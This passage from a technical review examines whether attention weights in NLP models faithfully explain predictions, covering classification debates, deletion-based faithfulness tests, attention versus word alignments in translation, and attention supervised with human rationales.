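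In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their search for alternative attention weights, for two reasons. First, Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly and separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with trained parameters, and nobody had shown that a single network could produce all the alternatives. Second, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that finding another explanation does not make the first one false, so attention may be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

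Simple algebra supports them. In a two-class network, the prediction depends on the attention weights only through one number, Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the score that the final layer would give to vector j alone. For an IMDb film review of average length, 179 words, fixing that number and requiring the weights to sum to one gives two equations in 179 unknowns. The weights can therefore move in 177 independent directions without changing the prediction. Such alternative weights exist for almost any network, including one whose attention is sensible.

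Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, the simplest of which replaces learned attention with equal weights. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than one point. Because learned attention made so little difference, Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets as irrelevant to the dispute. One of these datasets had also produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, so part of their negative result came from a task that hardly required attention.

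They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on short film reviews (the SST dataset) but widely on medical records of patients without diabetes. This variation makes the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less surprising, and it is a reason not to read much into any one network's attention on them.

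In the third test, they took the attention weights of a trained LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. The fourth test answers their own objection about single texts. They trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere, with the loss

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

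where a is the new network, b the original, and TVD the total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference in predicted probability. This is an attention loss with its sign reversed, since it rewards distance from the target. The table shows F1 scores for both tests.

| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 77.5 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 90.2 |
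| LSTM, equal | 70.6 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| Simple network, equal | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Simple network, learned | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Simple network, from the LSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Simple network, from the imitator | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. Attention therefore carries information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show that the LSTM relied on those words. The LSTM processes the whole text before it computes the weights, so the weights may identify useful words without reflecting how the LSTM reached its own prediction.

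The imitator's weights were mostly poor guides, but it reproduced the original model's predictions well. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train an imitator whose attention diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, with F1 no more than a point lower. On IMDb they reached a divergence of 0.615, near the limit of 0.69, with an F1 of 90.5. They concede that this should worry anyone who wants attention to give a single faithful explanation. For supervised attention, the result matters more than the dispute that prompted it, because it shows that an added loss can change attention substantially while leaving the predictions almost unchanged.

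In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), all four researchers from the two sides agree that shading input words by attention weights is misleading when the encoder has already mixed those words together.

### Testing explanations by deleting words

Most later tests of faithfulness change the text and observe the output. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the leave-one-out importance of word xᵢ as

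g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where f(y | x) is the probability of the predicted label y for the text x, and x₋ᵢ is the text without that word. This measure misses words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", deleting either word may change nothing, although the prediction rests on the two together.

Deleting several words at once reduces this problem. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, define two scores for a set of words r that an explanation marks as important:

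comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here m is the probability the model gave to its predicted label when it read the full text. Suppose a classifier rates a review as negative with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.40 without the marked words and to 0.85 with only the marked words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but so is lower sufficiency, despite its name. To score attention weights, DeYoung and colleagues mark the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

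DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with gradients and with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention matched the human rationales best on five of the seven datasets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness score of the three methods on all seven. For film reviews it scored 0.129, against 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME. They see this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful, as Zhong and colleagues had also reported in 2019. On sufficiency, however, attention did slightly better than gradients on five datasets, so which method seems more faithful can depend on the score a researcher uses.

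Feng and colleagues used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word for as long as the model keeps its prediction. The remaining words often made no sense, although they should have been the essential ones. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, a question-answering model kept its correct answer when the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 on reduced questions like this one, compared with 81 on the full questions.

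Feng and colleagues blame models' overconfidence when inputs are unlike the training data. This weakness affects all the deletion tests, because a review with half its words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier is trained on single words and the test replaces each word with a blank symbol absent from the training data. The score then depends on the classifier's output for the blank. Training never adjusted that output, so it is determined largely by chance factors such as the random starting values.

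Their remedy is to add shortened copies of the texts to the training data, with the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the scores changed a lot. On a collection of yes-or-no questions, the most comprehensive of the random word sets that Hase and colleagues tried scored 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models that had trained on shortened texts. Researchers can also raise these scores artificially. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports raising the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 on one dataset without changing the F1 on the task itself. Comparing supervised and unsupervised attention is further complicated because it involves two models, and one may simply react more strongly to broken text.

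### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now disagree more about the meaning of "explanation" than about the experiments. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) reject both dismissing attention and accepting it uncritically. They recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses, then testing them with experiments such as switching off individual heads. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, treats attention alone as inadequate for explaining Transformers. Researchers in other fields are more accepting. A physics paper, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), cites a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation.

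That modest claim is hard to refute, but it is of little use until someone checks the particular model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument to defend attention over the sentences of a legal case, then checks its model by removing the sentences with the highest weights and observing the effect on its predictions.

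Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the question in language models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the behaviour of GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not change. Replacing the tokens did affect predictions in some models, so Dangal and Shakya conclude that the tokens contribute through what their vectors contain rather than through how much attention they receive. The evidence is weak because the average weight rose only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014, and they confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions away, whereas they found no effect at distances of 40 to 90.

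### Why matching a target is not enough

Because an attention loss ignores what the weighted vectors contain, a good match can hide a reliance on other words.

Take a text of two words with input vectors x₁ and x₂. The encoder leaves the first vector alone and mixes the second:

h₁ = x₁

h₂ = 0.2x₂ + 0.8x₁

Suppose human annotators consider the second word decisive and the target is (0.1, 0.9). Training succeeds completely, and the attention is (0.1, 0.9) too. The attention layer then produces

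0.1h₁ + 0.9h₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.18x₂ + 0.72x₁ = 0.82x₁ + 0.18x₂

The KL divergence from the target is zero, and a heatmap would shade the second word. But if the two input vectors are about equally large and the classifier treats them alike, the output depends mostly on the first word.

No other choice of weights would fix this. With weight a on h₂, the output is (1 − 0.2a)x₁ + 0.2a x₂, so even full attention to the second position gives the second word a share of only 0.2. Increasing that share would require changing the encoder. The attention loss does send a gradient into the encoder, because the scores depend on h₁ and h₂, but this gradient only pushes the encoder toward vectors that receive the right scores. The loss can therefore be low when the encoder marks the second position as important but still fills it with information from the first.

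The attention weights in this example correctly show that h₂ supplies most of the output. They mislead only if a reader treats the weight on a vector as the importance of the word at that position. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found the same difference between vectors and words in trained networks, where attention correlated better with the leave-one-out importance of the encoder's vectors than with that of the input words.

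Transformers add a second problem, because information can bypass the supervised weights altogether. Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward part, a self-attention layer computes for position i

xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ W⁽ʰ⁾ xⱼ

where h runs over the heads and the matrix W⁽ʰ⁾ determines what head h passes on. The first term is the residual connection, which carries the position's own vector forward without any attention. If the loss supervises only one head, as it did in Garg and colleagues' translation model, the other heads remain free to attend to anything. Training could also shrink the supervised head's matrix towards zero, and that head would then match its target perfectly and contribute nothing. Supervising every head would close some of these routes, but the residual connection and the mixing in earlier layers would remain.

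A common correction, attention rollout, adds the residual connection back in. It averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position keeping its own vector, and multiplies the results over the layers:

Ã = Π (A + I)/2

If the first position gives itself a weight of 0.1 and the second position 0.9, one layer of rollout changes these to 0.55 and 0.45, so the first position now has the larger weight. Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual, and it still leaves out what the heads pass on. But the correction changes the scores a great deal. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a comparison of language models, found that rollout scores were almost uncorrelated with average attention (r² of at most 0.054). It also found that models with similar attention often responded differently when words were removed.

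Training can even make attention understate words on which a model relies heavily.

### When supervision could help

Supervision could still make attention weights more faithful if it led the model to use the words it is trained to attend to. This is most likely where ordinary training leaves useful information unused, as it did with the ambiguous pronouns that Yin and colleagues studied. Faithfulness also depends on the network's design. With a single attention layer and an encoder that mixes little information between words, a word with almost no weight has few other ways to influence the output.

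Jain and colleagues proposed a stricter design that splits the task between two networks. An extractor selects a passage, and a separate classifier, trained only on such passages, makes the prediction from that passage alone. The passage is therefore a faithful account of what the classifier used, however complicated the classifier is. The extractor can learn its selections from another model's attention weights or gradients, which do not have to be faithful themselves, and human rationales can serve as additional training labels. Training on human data has a guaranteed effect here, because the classifier cannot use a word that the extractor leaves out. The design involves a trade-off between short passages and accurate predictions. Faithfulness is guaranteed only for the classifier, because the extractor reads the entire text and how it chooses a passage remains unexplained.

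## Whether alignment-like attention explains a translation

A word alignment records which words correspond in two finished sentences, but not which words a particular network used to produce one of them. Researchers have still often treated agreement with an alignment as the sign of a good explanation, because it seems to give them a correct answer to compare attention with, which text classification lacks. A bilingual annotator can mark the corresponding source word for most words of a translation. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024), for instance, evaluates explainability by correlating attention with statistical alignments.

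### Where attention departs from the alignment

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two recurrent networks on 4.2 million sentence pairs without any alignment loss. They then measured the gap between the networks' attention and hand-made alignments on 508 German-English sentence pairs, using the same cross-entropy that other groups were using as a training loss. To turn the alignments into attention weights, they split the weight for each English word evenly among its linked German words, or across the whole German sentence if it had no links. They compared the gap for each word with its prediction loss, which depends on the probability the network gave to the reference word.

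Of the two networks, the one whose attention was closer to the word alignments also translated better. It fed its previous attention result back into the decoder, and on these sentences it had an alignment error rate of 37% and a BLEU score of 27.2, against 60% and 23.9 for the other. Within the better network, however, the relation depended on the kind of word. Attention was closest to the alignment for nouns, and the average gap was almost twice as large for verbs, yet the network predicted verbs better than nouns. For verbs, the size of the gap also correlated little with the prediction loss.

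On average, 54% of the attention fell on aligned words. The share was 73% for numerals, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles. For verbs, 16% of the attention to other words went to adverbs (including negation) and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. These four groups received about 22% of a verb's total attention. They plausibly help, since a subject can determine the verb's ending and an object can settle its meaning. Another 14% of the attention to other words went to punctuation marks, which are harder to see as useful context.

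Ghader and Monz conclude that alignment training is useful for nouns but would make attention lose useful information when the network translates verbs. They think this explains why Chen and colleagues gained much more on product titles than on talks. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not train a network on alignments to check it. The comparison between nouns and verbs is weak evidence by itself, because a text usually contains more different nouns than verbs, which makes nouns harder to predict regardless of attention. The low correlation suggests that attending to words other than the aligned ones does little harm to the translation of verbs, but it does not show that doing so helps.

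Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, also argued that attention may go to a verb's subject and object because they disambiguate the verb. For systems in six language directions, they used fast_align to link the words of each source sentence to the system's own output, then compared these links with the system's attention. In five directions, the source word with the highest weight was the linked word for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words. From German to English, the figure was only 14.9%. In the German-English example they plotted, every weight seemed to be one position away from the expected word, although the system translated well.

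Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. The encoder, which reads the sentence in both directions, may have stored much of each word's content in its neighbour's vector. The network would then have used the right word even though its attention weights were highest on the neighbour. The language pair alone cannot be the cause, because Ghader and Monz got much better alignments from German to English.

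### What an alignment target tells the network to ignore

A translator may need context that an alignment leaves out. Suppose a network is translating a German verb and gives an attention weight of 0.5 to the verb, 0.2 to its subject, 0.2 to a negation and 0.1 to the final full stop. The alignment links only the verb, so the target is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the attention scores is (−0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). Training on this loss lowers the score of the negation twice as strongly as that of the full stop, because the negation had twice the weight. Only the translation loss can distinguish useful context from irrelevant words.

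Translation may still suffer little, because the encoder's vector for the verb can also contain information about the subject and the negation. This could be one reason alignment losses rarely lowered BLEU. But the heatmap would then no longer show the negation's influence, which was partly visible before supervision.

### Alignments read from gradients

A network can also rely on aligned words without its attention showing it. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, start from the fact that a decoder computes attention before it chooses the next word. If two possible next words correspond to different source words, the attention weights are the same for both, so they cannot be right for both. A gradient can differ, because it belongs to the probability of one particular word. Their score for source word i and output word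 t is

ψ(i, t) = (∂p(t)/∂wᵢ) · wᵢ

where wᵢ is the embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. The product roughly estimates how much the probability of t would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. It is negative for a word that counts against t. Because single gradients are noisy, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings 30 times and averaged the results.

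| Network, German to English | AER from attention | AER from one gradient | AER from averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| Recurrent | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

On the same data, fast_align scored 28.4% and GIZA++ 21.0%. Ding and colleagues changed no parameters, so the networks had learned more about alignment than could be read from their attention. The gap for the Transformer is partly due to a weak baseline, because Ding and colleagues took attention from the last layer, which Garg and colleagues found to align much worse than the layer before it.

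These results allow some optimism about alignment supervision. If ordinary networks already rely mostly on aligned words, moving attention onto those words could bring the heatmap closer to what the network does. But the gradient method looks good here because its alignments match human ones. Averaging changed the Transformer's AER by 41 points, and a low AER is not independent evidence for the averaged version. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for such methods because it is ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

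Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, devised a test that needs no alignments. For each explanation method, they kept only the highest-ranked source word and the highest-ranked earlier word of the translation. They trained a small separate network to predict the translation system's next word from these two words. If this network has low perplexity, the two words carry much of the information behind the system's prediction.

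Ranking words by the effect of deleting them gave a perplexity of 5.5 on a German-English Transformer, compared with 10.7 for the size of the gradient, 13.8 for attention, and 119.5 for the product of gradient and embedding without averaging. Attention was at a disadvantage because the other methods rank words for an output that the system has already chosen, so the words they select can reveal something about that output.

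Li and colleagues also compared this ranking of the four methods with a ranking by AER. The rankings agreed on two of three test sets. On the third, from Chinese to English, attention had a lower AER than the size of the gradient (42.1% against 49.3%) but a worse perplexity (27.3 against 16.5). AER therefore seems to be a rough guide to which method best explains a fixed network. This conclusion does not carry over to supervised networks, because supervision changes the network and trains its attention on nearly the same thing that AER measures. AER also leaves out output words without a link, which made up 5% to 9% of the words in these test sets.

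### Attention that switches the source off

Some of the worst alignment errors are informative. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) studied a German-English Transformer that often put most of its cross-attention on the end-of-sentence symbol or the final full stop. These weights are plainly wrong as alignments, but in each head the value vector of the end-of-sentence symbol had almost zero length, so attending to it added almost nothing to the decoder's state.

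Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to an end symbol whose value vector has length 0.02, and 0.1 to a word whose value vector has length 1. The end symbol contributes a vector of length 0.018 and the word one of length 0.1. The large weight mainly limits how much the source contributes, while the residual connection carries forward the decoder's information from the words it has already written. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the network from five random starting points, and in one of the runs the full stop played this role instead of the end symbol.

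In one of their examples, the decoder's attention was largely on the empty tokens when it predicted "gentlemen" after "ladies and", a phrase that nearly determines the next word. To check what the network relied on, they added a little noise to the embeddings of either the source or the translation so far, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. Predictions made with much attention on the empty tokens depended heavily on the translation so far. For 49% of prepositions in the test set, more than half of the attention was on these tokens, compared with 24% of nouns and 7% of numerals.

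Attention can therefore fail to align words and still reveal something true about the prediction. The evidence is weaker than the paper's wording suggests, since much of the analysis examines a single sentence, but it does fit the earlier finding that function words align worst.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also tried setting the weights on the empty tokens to zero before extracting the alignment. This lowered AER from 47.7% to 39.3% and made the heatmap look more sensible. But the heatmap was less faithful, because it no longer showed that the network had hardly used the source for some words.

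An alignment loss could have a similar effect, because it would train the network to attend to "Kollegen" when it writes "gentlemen", whether or not it needs the German word at that point. Mi and colleagues' rule for unlinked words, which directs attention to the end-of-sentence symbol, happens to match what this Transformer learned by itself. In their recurrent network, though, that position held a summary of the sentence, so the same attention weight would have meant nearly the opposite.

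### Rewarding attention that affects the output

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) applied the tests from the dispute over text classifiers to a recurrent German-English system. They changed the attention weights for one output word at a time, by removing the highest weight, making all weights equal or shuffling them, and checked whether the system still produced the same word. It produced "accessible" with its attention on the German "verfügbar", and still produced it when they moved the attention to "alle" ("everyone").

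At least one of the three changes left the output word the same for 68% of function words and 21% of content words, or about 53% of all output. The symbol that ends a translation stayed the same in 94% of cases, so attention is of little use for explaining why a system stopped too early. The system still needed the source sentence. With all attention weights set to zero, it reproduced no content words, and the only function words it got right were commas.

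In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), the same three researchers turned these tests into a score and then into a training objective. The score is the share of output words that change under all three disturbances:

F = (output words that pass the tests) / (all output words)

A count of changed words has no useful gradient, so for training they replaced it with a probability. Let ŷ be the word that the network writes with its own attention, and let a′ be the disturbed attention. The objective is

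L = L_task + λ log p(ŷ | x, a′)

Minimising the second term makes the original word improbable when the attention is wrong. If a network still gives "century" a probability of 0.8 after its highest attention weight is removed, the term is log 0.8, or −0.22. If training lowers that probability to 0.1, the term falls to −2.30. Moradi and colleagues stopped rewarding reductions below −2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%, because the logarithm has no lower limit and would otherwise outweigh the translation loss. The full version combines the three disturbances, with weights of 0.5 for removing the highest weight, 0.375 for equal weights and 0.125 for shuffling.

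Networks learned poorly when trained with this objective from the start, apparently because they first had to learn to give correct translations a reasonable probability. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary recurrent network first and then fine-tuned it with the objective. The table gives F as a percentage. The BLEU scores come from separate runs, and each is an average over three models. In those runs, the ordinary models also received the extra training steps.

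| Language pair and training | F, content words | F, function words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech-English, ordinary | 78 | 33 | 19.68 |
| Czech-English, faithfulness objective | 89 | 82 | 20.40 |
| German-English, ordinary | 76 | 32 | 24.85 |
| German-English, faithfulness objective | 89 | 86 | 25.21 |

Faithfulness by this measure rose, and BLEU did not fall. The small gains may come from regularisation, since the objective discourages the decoder from relying on previous words to predict the next one. In one example, the ordinary system translated "im norden" ("in the north") as "from north america", while the fine-tuned one produced only "from north".

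The training used the same tests as the evaluation, so a decoder might learn to recognise unnatural attention and change its output for that reason alone. Fine-tuning on shuffled weights alone raised the share of function words that passed the equal-weights test from 48% to 97%. The network had therefore not just memorised one disturbance, but it could still have learned to detect disturbances in general. Even if it passed without doing so, the result would concern the encoder's vectors rather than the words at those positions.

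The low initial scores for function words also need careful interpretation, because the ordinary network could often produce "of" or a comma without relying much on the source, and an accurate explanation would have shown that. The objective made the network depend more on its attention for such words, so it changed the network's behaviour as well as the quality of the explanation. Moradi and colleagues note that one could exempt function words from the objective if this dependence is unwanted.

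An alignment loss specifies where the attention weights should go but doesn't test whether the output would change if they went elsewhere. Moradi and colleagues' objective tests this but sets no preferred position, so a network whose attention is always one word off could score perfectly. They reject AER as a test of faithfulness for a related reason. If a system mistranslates a word because it used the wrong part of the source, a faithful explanation should show that part, but AER counts this as an error.

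Alignment targets usually concentrate the weight on one or two words. In one control experiment, they fine-tuned a network to concentrate its attention, without specifying where. In the Czech-English network, the average entropy of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 0.69 to 0.35. The score for function words stayed at 33%, and the score for content words fell from 78% to 73%. The faithfulness objective, by contrast, left the attention slightly more spread out than before. Sharper weights alone did not help, so any gain in faithfulness from alignment supervision would have to come from where the weights go.

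### The untested supervised head

More recent work has not settled whether alignment-like attention explains a translation. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, tried to judge explanation methods by how useful their output is to another network. From trained translation models, they extracted maps of which source word mattered most for each output word, then built these maps into the encoder self-attention of new models. From French to English, maps derived from attention raised BLEU from 28.8 to 40.0, while maps derived from gradients raised it only to 30.0. From English to Danish, the attention maps raised it from 13.9 to 38.7.

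Gains this large are suspicious because the new models also received a map for every test sentence. Each map was made from the sentence and its translation, so it could leak information about the answer. As what was in effect a control, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested maps that simply marked which source and target words share a part of speech. These maps contain no information about any model's decisions, yet from French to English they raised BLEU to 43.5, more than any of the explanation methods did. The experiment measures how much a map helps a model translate, which is a poor guide to whether the map is faithful.

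None of these studies applied erasure or gradient tests to an attention head trained on word alignments. The closest is the masking experiment by Yin and colleagues, whose targets were context words chosen by translators. A lower AER after supervision is therefore not yet evidence of greater faithfulness. Some of the best aligners probably don't explain the translation, because of how they are designed. Garg and colleagues' most accurate weights come from the second decoder pass, which is not used in ordinary translation. The modules that later groups added to frozen networks are not used in it either.

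The question is still open for heads that take part in the translation, but it would be easy to test. A researcher could train two networks from the same starting values, one with an alignment loss and one without, then remove the highest attention weight at each output word and count how often the word changes. Supervision seems more likely to help in a recurrent network, where the decoder draws on the source mainly through a single set of attention weights, than in a Transformer with dozens of unsupervised heads.

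## Tests of whether supervised attention is more faithful in text classification

Researchers have tested the faithfulness of supervised attention mostly on text classifiers, using rationales (words that annotators mark as justifying a label) as targets. These tests are relevant to alignments and gaze because the loss is the same and only the target distribution differs. Rationales give the method its best chance because they identify the words that justify a label more directly than alignments or gaze do, although researchers later tried gaze as a substitute for rationales. If attention trained on rationales is still unfaithful, other targets are unlikely to do better. Success with rationales is weaker evidence about other targets, because it may depend on training attention on the specific words a classifier needs.

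### Finding the most influential word

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained networks on two corpora to judge how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. GFBF (Good-For/Bad-For) records whether one person or event helps or harms another, and its rationales average fewer than two words. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, the key word is "hurt". MPQA (Multi-Perspective Question Answering) records opinions in news text, and its rationales average more than four words.

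The network was an LSTM with one attention layer, which also received each word's distance from the two parties. The target attention divided the weight equally among the words of the rationale, or among all words if the sentence expressed no relation between the parties. Zhong and colleagues used KL divergence as the attention loss and set λ to 0.3.

Supervising attention raised classification accuracy from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. When the network also had to detect whether there was any relation, supervision raised its F-score by about five points on both corpora. Predicting the rationale as a second output helped less in all four settings. The training sets were small, with about 700 labelled relations per run on GFBF and 2,450 on MPQA, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Zhong and colleagues did not try a random control target, so some of the gain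 could come from regularisation.

The faithfulness test masks each word in turn and counts a word as the most influential if masking it most reduces the network's confidence in its prediction. Two scores then measure how easily a person who saw only the attention weights could find that word. The first, probes-needed, is the word's rank when the words are sorted by attention from highest to lowest. The second, mass-needed, is the total attention on the words ranked above it. Suppose five words have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and the third is the most influential. Probes-needed is then 3 and mass-needed is 0.7. The printed formula for mass-needed adds 1 to this sum, but all the reported values are below 1, so the extra 1 is probably left over from the formula for probes-needed.

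On GFBF, supervision made the influential word much easier to find.

| Score on GFBF | Trained without rationales | Trained with 100 | Trained with all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes-needed, correct predictions | 8.46 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Probes-needed, wrong predictions | 8.71 | 3.24 | 2.68 |
| Mass-needed, correct predictions | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Mass-needed, wrong predictions | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

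This is some of the best evidence that an attention loss can make attention more faithful. The effect held for wrong predictions, where an explanation is most useful, and 100 rationales were enough to produce most of it. Supervision probably changed the network's behaviour as well as its attention weights, since accuracy rose by eight points. The human rationale word was also near the top of the ranking, at 1.55 probes on average, so the key word was mostly the same for the network, its attention and the annotators.

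On MPQA, training the attention made it more convincing to people, but it was still poor at identifying the word that most influenced the network. Crowd workers compared the trained and untrained attention on sentences that both networks had classified correctly. They preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time, the untrained attention 18.0% of the time, and neither in the rest. With the trained attention, finding the most influential word took 16.98 probes and 0.688 of the attention mass. Zhong and colleagues call this worse than chance, which they put at a mass of 0.5.

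That chance level is too low. If the influential word were equally likely to have any rank, the expected mass above it would be 0.5 only for nearly equal weights, and more for concentrated ones. It would be 0.58 in the five-word example above, and about 0.68 in a ten-word sentence where one word has a weight of 0.55 and the rest have about 0.05 each. The MPQA result is therefore consistent with attention that was merely uninformative about the most influential word. Likewise, 16.98 probes is what chance would give in a 33-word sentence. Correcting the chance level also weakens the claim that untrained attention on GFBF was systematically wrong.

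### Whether long rationales are to blame

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the MPQA rationales contain words the network does not need. For example, the target for the rationale "dissatisfaction over" gives both words equal weight. But spare words are unlikely to explain why finding the most influential word took an average of 17 probes. If attention matched its target and that word was in the rationale, finding it would take no more probes than the rationale has words. The longest rationale among the printed MPQA examples has only 14 words, and the average is far shorter. Either the most influential word was often outside the rationale, or the attention often missed the rationale in new sentences.

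Redundancy could also matter because masking any one word in a rationale such as "has no greater desire than" may barely change the prediction. The most influential word is then almost arbitrary, and even faithful attention might not rank it highly. Masking whole phrases would have shown whether the test or the attention was at fault. Zhong and colleagues also give no faithfulness scores for untrained attention on MPQA, so supervision may have increased faithfulness, reduced it or left it unchanged.

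Separate evidence suggests that human rationales are not ideal attention targets. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to judge the location, cleanliness and service of hotels, using 200 labelled reviews for each aspect. All the classifiers started from an encoder pretrained on beer reviews. The researchers compared human rationales with "oracle" attention taken from a network trained on many labelled reviews.

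| Attention target | Mean accuracy, hotel reviews | Mean accuracy, beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| Human rationales | 85.2 | 75.4 |
| Attention predicted from rationales | 88.4 | 77.6 |
| Oracle attention | 90.0 | 78.0 |

On hotels, rationales barely helped, while oracle attention added five points. Bao and colleagues point out that a rationale marks each word as relevant or not, varies between annotators and is not designed for any particular network. They therefore trained a second model on beer reviews to convert rationales into the attention weights that a well-trained network would use. In the rationale "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", this model put most of the weight on "cleanest", "rooms", "clean" and "bathroom". The cosine distance between its weights and the oracle attention was about half that between the rationales and the oracle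 attention.

Such a target should conflict less with the task loss because it comes from a network that solved the same kind of task. The resulting attention may not be more faithful, however. Bao and colleagues did not test this, and the oracle was itself the ordinary attention of a recurrent network. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that supervision by human annotation could make attention more plausible, but that specific instructions to annotators might harm classification.

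### What human judges preferred

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to judge supervised explanations of whole film reviews. They compared two convolutional networks that encode each sentence separately and take a weighted sum of the encodings. One learns the weights from the task alone, while the other weights each sentence by its predicted probability of being part of a human rationale.

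The supervised network classified 90.0% of the 200 test reviews correctly and the unsupervised one 88.5%, a difference of three reviews. For the 166 reviews that both classified correctly, workers saw two copies of the review, each with one network's top three sentences highlighted, and judged which set better supported the label. They preferred the supervised network's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the unsupervised network's for 20%, and rated the rest as equal. In one positive review, the unsupervised network's top sentence described New York society in the film's plot, while the supervised network's top sentence praised the performances.

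The workers judged how well the sentences supported the label, not whether the network had used them. They would have given the same answers if an annotator had chosen the sentences, so the test measures plausibility. It does show that supervision can produce explanations people prefer, which higher overlap with rationales does not guarantee.

Strout and colleagues also looked at the few reviews that both networks misclassified. The supervised network tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the unsupervised network highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. If this pattern holds, the supervised explanations might be more faithful, since they match the network's decision, but they would also make mistakes harder for a user to notice. Strout and colleagues consider the sample too small to draw a conclusion.

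### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness on the same posts

The *HateXplain* data set (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) allows all three properties to be compared. Annotators labelled about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words behind each hateful or offensive label. They marked between five and six words per post, out of 23 on average. The attention target is the average of the annotators' marks, passed through a softmax. For normal posts, it is uniform.

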